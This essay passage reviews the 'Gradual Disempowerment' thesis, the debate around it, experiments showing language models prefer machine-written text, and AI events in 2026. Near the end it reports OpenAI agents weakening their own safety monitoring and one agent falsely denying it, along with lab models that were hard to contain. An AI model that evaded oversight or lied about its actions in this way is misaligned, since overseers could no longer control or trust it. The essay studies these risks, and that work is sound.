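"Gradual Disempowerment" also describes how a failure could spread. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Favourable laws then bring them more profit. AI also gives governments new ways to influence what citizens believe, which makes it harder for citizens to organise against companies or governments.

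Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in this account runs in one direction. People also react against technologies by forming movements and starting conflicts, and Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Expectations alone can cause upheaval, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank. Jedlička therefore expects that the approach of very powerful AI could break social trends before the AI arrives.

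The criticism is a little too sweeping, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer "not necessarily", because competition displaces those who resist. But they say much more about why resistance might fail than about when it has worked. The best test of their argument would be a strong backlash while employers and armies still need people. Such a backlash might not end well, and Jedlička's own alternative includes major social conflict.

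### Remedies without a plan

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes four kinds of remedy. The first is measurement, such as tracking labour's share of income and AI's share of the work of drafting laws. The second is limiting AI's influence, such as through rules that keep humans in charge of certain decisions or taxes on AI income that fund redistribution. The third is strengthening human influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for the interests of the person they serve. The fourth is basic research on how to keep a civilisation of interacting people, institutions and AIs aligned, which continues the "ecosystem alignment" that Kulveit called for in 2022.

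Limits on AI disadvantage whoever adopts them first, so the second group depends on international coordination. Delegates would help only if people could trust them and institutions had to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) kept that admission when the paper passed peer review at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2025. The new version has a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, but its abstract has only small changes of wording, and its plain-language summary repeats the original executive summary's main claims. ICML uses the label "position" for papers that argue for a view, so acceptance doesn't mean that reviewers confirmed the forecast.

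### Would aligned AIs warn people?

The leading objection in the *Gradual Disempowerment* thread on LessWrong concerns single-single alignment, in which one AI does what one person or developer wants. A commenter doubted that people would gradually lose power if this worked and cost little extra. Christiano had made a similar argument elsewhere. On this view, people don't want to end up powerless, so they would ask their AIs what was coming. The AIs would tell them and help them prevent it, perhaps by inventing new ways for people to coordinate.

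Another commenter agreed with half of this but argued, on the pessimistic side, that an AI doesn't make people wiser by satisfying their foolish preferences. Someone may want to avoid upsetting the status quo, or not to hear doubts about a cherished belief, and an AI can respect those wishes while its user heads for disaster. Developers could build an AI that nudges people towards wiser preferences, but they would then be steering users by their own idea of wisdom.

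Kulveit replied that similar thoughts had led him to write about self-unalignment. His intuition was that amplifying conflicting values through many rounds of AI assistance can lead to "arbitrary places, including very bad". He acknowledged that existing AIs sometimes extrapolate human values in surprisingly sane ways, so people might get lucky.

In *Shell Games and Flinches* he makes a different and probably stronger point. The objection assumes an AI that represents you personally, but the most capable AIs will more likely come from companies and governments. Weaker AI will already have changed those institutions' goals before they build superhuman systems. An AI can then be perfectly loyal to its maker and still not serve most people. This doesn't show that nobody would get good advice, though, and a well-advised minority might be enough to change course.

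### Ownership, votes and law

One commenter disputed the second claim, pointing out that plenty of rich people keep their influence without contributing work or ideas. Another asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, since if AI-run companies make enormous profits, their owners should receive them and be able to spend them as they like. This commenter wanted a concrete story, plausible at every step, that ends with AIs pursuing goals no human endorses rather than with a few very wealthy humans.

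A co-author answered that shareholders, and many chief executives, already understand little of what goes on inside their companies. The commenter replied that companies still mostly serve their shareholders. Someone with an index fund might also not own the right things after a radical change in technology. Beren Millidge, whom the paper cites, had argued that owning capital won't prevent disempowerment. The shareholder objection is still a good one for owners, but it doesn't apply to people who own little, unless someone redistributes to them.

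Legal scholars rely on redistribution in *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for businesses that AI agents run and humans own. They expect people to keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. They think taxes on AI may distort the economy less than taxes on people, because AIs may not value leisure, and that governments could direct the money to those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would probably ask why the state would keep listening to these voters, and the right to vote doesn't ensure that it will.

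*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) puts this question into a bargaining model. The gains an AI gets from trading with humans fall to zero as its dependence on them ends. Self-interest alone is then enough to protect humans only while

dependence on humans + cost of conflict > the share of resources humans need.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that humans need 5% of resources, the AI's dependence on them is worth 3%, and it would lose 4% in a conflict. The sum is 7%, so the humans are safe. If the dependence falls to zero, the sum is only 4%, and they are no longer safe. If the AI obeys its owners, the same reasoning applies to the owners, and the outcome for everyone else also depends on how much the owners care about them.

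The model assumes that the AI wants the resources humans hold, as an AI with insatiable goals would. Even then, laws that remained binding after humans lost their leverage would protect them. The disagreement is therefore about whether such laws can exist, which the model can't be used to determine.

### Misalignment, or rule by a few

In his 2025 critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson praises the argument about culture but thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few humans. He finds such paths much less worrying than the risks from power-seeking AI, and values gradual disempowerment mainly as a way to understand other dangers, such as the concentration of power. He adds that people could deal with many of the problems as they appear, and that handing control to well-aligned AI might even be good.

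A defender of the thesis replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and handles the developer's conflicting wishes reasonably well, the scenario can happen without misalignment. If it means that an AI carries out the considered wishes of all humanity, Davidson is right by definition, because any bad outcome then counts as misalignment.

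This answers only half of Davidson's point. AIs that are loyal in the ordinary sense could easily leave most people powerless, but they would still be loyal to somebody. For no human to be in control, the last few owners would have to lose control too. One supporter of the thesis suggested that competition would bring this about, because an owner who cares only about growth outlasts the others, and by then has abandoned whatever the growth was for. That could happen, but the paper gives much better reasons to expect most people to lose influence than to expect everyone to.

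Davidson suggests fixing problems as they appear, but "Gradual Disempowerment" claims that the loss of human influence becomes effectively irreversible. His approach would work if people saw the problems while they still had the power to act, which is why the paper's remedies begin with measurement.

### Would a takeover come first?

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome, but only "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first". Kulveit agrees in *Shell Games and Flinches* that the gradual thesis is most relevant where a rapid loss of control doesn't come first, and he calls the risk from sudden jumps in capability "real and unacceptably high".

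He adds that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely. A commenter asked whether he meant coups by people using AI or by AI itself, which the post doesn't make clear. The co-author who discussed shareholders was more explicit. He was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he thought it increases the risk of takeover, much as a race between developers does, but he conceded that the paper hadn't worked this out.

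Comparisons of the two risks depend on what people count under each. A commenter in the LessWrong thread gave about 40% to either gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power, and about 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AI after countermeasures. Davidson doesn't treat gradual disempowerment as an important risk of its own but does worry about power concentration, so he and the commenter may disagree less than it seems.

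The two kinds of loss may also be hard to separate in practice. One critic of the thesis drew an analogy to how European kings lost power. Louis XVI resisted his assembly and was executed, and British kings then gave up their remaining powers peacefully when Parliament asked. Similarly, AIs might take some countries by force, and the rest might surrender without a fight.

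## Experiments, later arguments and events, 2025–2026

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues mostly from economics and history and contains no experiments. In July 2025 Kulveit and five colleagues published a related experiment, *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. A first version dates from July 2024, so they didn't design it to test *Gradual Disempowerment*. They tested whether language models that make choices for people favour text written by language models.

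### A taste for machine-written text

The design follows a method economists use to study discrimination, in which employers receive identical job applications under different names. Laurito and colleagues collected 109 product listings from an online shop, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. They had five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) write their own versions. They then gave each model a human text and a machine text about the same item and asked it to recommend one, presenting every pair in both orders.

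For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human listing to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list alone. For papers, the writing model received the full text without the abstract and was told to roughly match the human abstract's length. For films, it received only the title and year. The film task is the least controlled comparison, because a model writing from memory may mention different parts of the plot than the human summary does.

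Laurito and colleagues had thirteen research assistants, six per task, make the same choices as the models without knowing who had written each text, because the machine text might have been better. They count as bias only how much more often the models chose machine text than people did.

| Task | GPT-4's text: chosen by people | GPT-4's text: chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text: chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text: chosen by models |
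|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap for products is very large. The models chose the human listings over GPT-4's in only 11% of comparisons, though people mostly preferred the human ones. The gaps for papers and films are much smaller, and one is slightly negative. These smaller gaps deserve little weight because each task had only six raters.

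The models also tended to pick whichever text came first (or, in some cases, second), which can hide a preference. Suppose a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine text in 90% of the remaining cases. Over both orders, it picks the machine text 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of the time, which understates its 90% preference when it chooses by content.

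Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the models may be responding to style rather than the author's identity, and that human text may be less polished. If models have learned what communicates well, Yu argued, their preference could reflect efficiency. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that shops often hire professional writers, and that they had used human raters to detect differences in quality. They accepted calling the effect a response to style. If "effective" means effective with AI readers, they added, then AI communicates better with AI agents than people do, which is the risk they had set out to study. Losing customers does a seller the same harm whether the cause is style or identity. Their answer about quality is weaker because it rests on so few raters.

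A reanalysis supports the style explanation. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the original data to check whether models especially like their own writing. The model for this is

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j],

where y_ij is how often model j picks model i's text over the human one. The term a_i captures how much every model likes i's writing, b_j captures how much j likes machine text in general, and γ is the extra amount when a model judges itself. On products, models picked their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, so γ is only 1.3 points. Across all three tasks it is 1.9 points, which could easily be chance, and the data would very probably have revealed an effect of 5 points. Żatuchin sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands and discloses the interest, but anyone can recompute the figures from public counts.

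A shared preference for AI-written text is probably worse for people than a preference by each model for its own output. If each model favoured only its own output, the biases of competing companies' models would partly cancel out. With a shared preference, human writers are at a disadvantage whichever company's model does the choosing. For now, they can easily avoid this by letting almost any good model write the text.

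All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and a full repeat on current models is still missing. Related work points in different directions:

- *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that models judging summaries prefer machine-written ones, including those by other models.
- Kulveit expected a similar effect for job applicants, as he wrote in a comment on the study that Futurism quoted, and Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models do favour their own résumés over human ones.
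- In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models chose between human and AI literary passages and picked the AI passage 49.5% of the time when neither had a label. When a label correctly credited it to "an award-winning AI", this fell to 41.0%, and when a label wrongly credited it to a human, it rose to 60.6%.
- *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) addresses a different question, whether models say they trust people or algorithms more. In a January 2026 rerun with newer models, the average gap was close to zero.

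So the preference seems to depend heavily on the task, and an explicit label can reverse it. Wording can still influence newer models, though. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, picked tools from a directory where providers write their own listings. Heavily praising a tool raised its share of picks by about 43 points, and the models gave checkable claims no more weight than praise.

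None of these experiments tested models in a market. The models in *AI–AI bias* made single choices between two descriptions, without prices, reviews, past dealings or any penalty for a bad purchase. Laurito and colleagues describe two ways the bias could matter. In the cautious scenario, AI assistants screen large numbers of applications and offers, and people have to pay a "gate tax" for a good model's help to get past this screening. In the speculative scenario, AI agents have writing abilities that people can't buy, and they gradually come to deal mostly with each other.

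The second is close to the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment*, but it requires much more than the measured bias. Companies would have to withhold their best models, and the bias would have to survive competition. Laurito and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's argument that biased employers lose out under perfect competition, along with later models in which frictions let bias persist. A company loses money if its purchasing agent buys worse goods because of nicer descriptions, so it has a reason to fix the agent. But this helps only if someone at the company still checks the purchases.

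### Why people might welcome replacement

In 2023 Kulveit and Hadshar speculated about an ideology that treats ceding power to AI as virtuous. Kulveit returned to the idea in October 2025 in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. AI successionism is the view that it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The essay is mostly about why this view might spread, whether or not it is true.

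The mechanism comes from the account of the brain in his 2018 post. If the brain tries to reduce prediction errors, a clash between two of a person's beliefs is an error too, and it feels bad. An idea that removes the clash can spread for that reason alone. Kulveit's main example is people who build AI. Most of them know the argument that humans may not stay in control of much more powerful minds, and they also think of themselves as good. Others dread extinction, feel sad about becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side, or have learned that technology generally makes life better. Successionism makes the builder a hero and the outcome a good one, which relieves all of these tensions.

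Its ingredients already exist. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children", and some writers call preferring humans a form of bigotry. Kulveit adds that chatbots can now spread such ideas too. Users may protect a chatbot character that claims to be conscious, which helps it get copied, although AI companies counteract this by training their assistants to seem harmless.

Richard Ngo objected that one could write almost the same essay about AI safety. He thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit granted that he should have used several examples, and said he had overlapping worries about the ideology of AI doom. When another commenter raised a similar objection, he replied that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help anyone predict or do anything and almost no philosophers endorse it.

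This reply relies on successionism being poorly supported, a question the essay had set aside. The mechanism also predicts too much, since it would fit the spread of competing justifications as well as the spread of successionism. People can relieve the same tension by deciding that the risk is low, or that it is better if the good guys build AI first, and Kulveit himself says such justifications are more common than successionism.

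### Economists and their assumptions

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, from February 2026, Kulveit criticises how economists study a world with AGI. An economic model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and the hard part is deciding what to keep. He argues that the usual choices suit an economy in which only people work, consume and want things:

- If AIs own capital and spend it on goals of their own, they are consumers as well as tools.
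- If AIs understand people much better than people understand themselves, they can change what people want, much as parents change what a five-year-old wants.
- Property often comes down to an entry in a database that a state is willing to enforce. Economists who assume secure property are therefore also assuming something about who governs.

The point about property is the most useful addition to the 2025 paper because it is a reply to shareholders who expect to keep their influence by owning the AI companies.

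His worked example is comparative advantage. According to this standard argument, people will still have work even if AI is better at everything, because AI will specialise where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. But this requires AI's time to be scarce. If a company can start another copy, it compares a person's wage with the cost of running that copy. Kulveit notes that the theory is then still literally true, but allows a wage of one ten-thousandth of the legal minimum. With a minimum of $10 an hour, that is a tenth of a cent an hour, and no company would hire anyone at that wage if it also had to explain the task.

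He also calculates that if an analysis takes ten make-or-break assumptions for granted, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the analysis holds in only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of cases. The calculation treats the assumptions as independent, so it is better as a warning than as an estimate.

In the comments on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, someone asked for a specific model whose conclusions fail once AIs consume or influence preferences, since forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share didn't seem to be affected. Kulveit named Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, and linked to critiques of both written by Claude. He put the chance that the central assumptions hold at around one in a thousand for Acemoglu and one in a hundred for Trammell, but didn't show how he reached these estimates.

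I think the commenter is right on the narrow point, since ordinary economics can reach gloomy conclusions. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person, and labour's share of GDP falls to zero. Restrepo's result leaves open what happens to the state and to property, which Kulveit wants economists to study next. He has some support among economists. One wrote in the thread that reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions, and Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, admits to having worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can.

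### Workshops, and what counts as one AI

The people around the paper also ran workshops on the world after AGI in July and December 2025, and announced another in April 2026. The workshops brought in economists such as Anton Korinek, whose lecture appeared as *The Economics of Transformative AI* and whom Kulveit names as someone who avoids the mistakes Kulveit criticises. Another talk became an essay in Kulveit's newsletter, *Boundedly Rational*, about the Xhosa, many of whom killed their cattle in the 1850s because of a prophecy and then starved. He uses the case to introduce an argument about cultural evolution that runs on AI. Raymond Douglas, the paper's other lead author, has led a research agenda that breaks the problem into projects others can take up. So far, the workshops and the agenda have mostly added questions and researchers rather than results.

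Separate work concerns the single agent at the centre of the takeover scenario. In April 2025 Kulveit wrote that AI safety often "implicitly assume[s] clear individuals—like humans". When a chatbot writes "I", the word could refer to one answer, one conversation, or the trained model behind millions of conversations. *The Artificial Self*, which Kulveit co-wrote in March 2026, addresses what an AI's self is. An experiment on personas that replicate themselves followed in April.

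This makes "one AI takes over" a less definite claim, because someone has to specify which of these units has the goal, but it doesn't make takeover less likely. A million copies of one model might fail to cooperate because their aims differ between conversations, or they might cooperate without communicating because they reason alike.

### Expectations and events

In 2022 Kulveit expected developers to encounter AIs that were bad at deception before any that were good at it. This has at least partly happened. Fortune (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so, ABC News (October 2026) reported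 in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. This fits "deceptive, but bad at it" fairly well, though OpenAI thought over-persistence might explain the behaviour.

The cases can't show that all deception is still clumsy, because OpenAI can publish only what it catches. Kulveit also hoped that developers who saw such signs would slow down or stop. Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff want training to stop, and both companies said they might slow down. People have noticed the warnings, but it is unclear whether anyone will act on them.

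His expectation that AGI would arrive in a changed political world looks correct so far. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI in the November midterms (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) finds little sign that AI decided votes outside some local contests, but judges strong AI legislation much more likely than before.

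It is harder to say whether successionism has spread. The Vox podcast The Gray Area calls it a "growing movement", but that is only an impression, and the idea goes back at least to Moravec's writing about machine heirs in the 1980s. The midterms suggest that it has not spread among the general public, since Transformer found that pro-safety campaign groups did well and the AI industry's did poorly. This is also some evidence for Jedlička's objection that people will resist. If successionism matters soon, it will probably be because a small number of people inside AI companies believe it.

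The central claim, that people lose influence, has the weakest evidence. Labour's share of US income had been drifting down since about 2000, so a further fall wouldn't show much about AI unless someone could separate the causes. The same goes for employment. Delegation is easier to see, at least in AI research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code that serves models.

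The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A researcher who costs the company $500,000 a year (an invented figure) costs $2,000 per working day. On the $1,000 test from the discussion of *Cyborg Periods*, a budget split this evenly between people and AI would put AI research well inside the cyborg period. But researchers can hand over tasks without losing influence, because they still choose the tasks. A better measure of influence would be how often people overrule an AI's decision and what they lose by doing so.

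The best evidence against a gradual process is the speed of AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these forecasts are right, there may be little time for states to stop needing taxpayers or for culture to drift before someone has a system capable of a takeover. Progress could still be continuous in Kulveit's sense but too fast for institutions to keep up with.

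Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. On that view, there is time for gradual disempowerment to happen and for people to respond to it. Gradual disempowerment would also remain relevant after a very fast transition, since people could survive the transition with aligned AI and then lose their influence.

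### Kulveit on takeover now

Kulveit has published no probability for a takeover or gradual disempowerment. His 2022 estimate concerned only pivotal acts. His clearest statement on takeover is still his February 2025 warning that the risk from sudden jumps in capability is too high to accept.

The successionism essay contains a less direct one. In a list of arguments he considers true, Kulveit writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways to replace humanity anyway are "force or trickery". In the same list, he warns against a "handover to moloch", where "moloch" is a nickname for destructive competition that nobody controls. So as of October 2025, he was still warning about both a seizure of power and a gradual loss of control.
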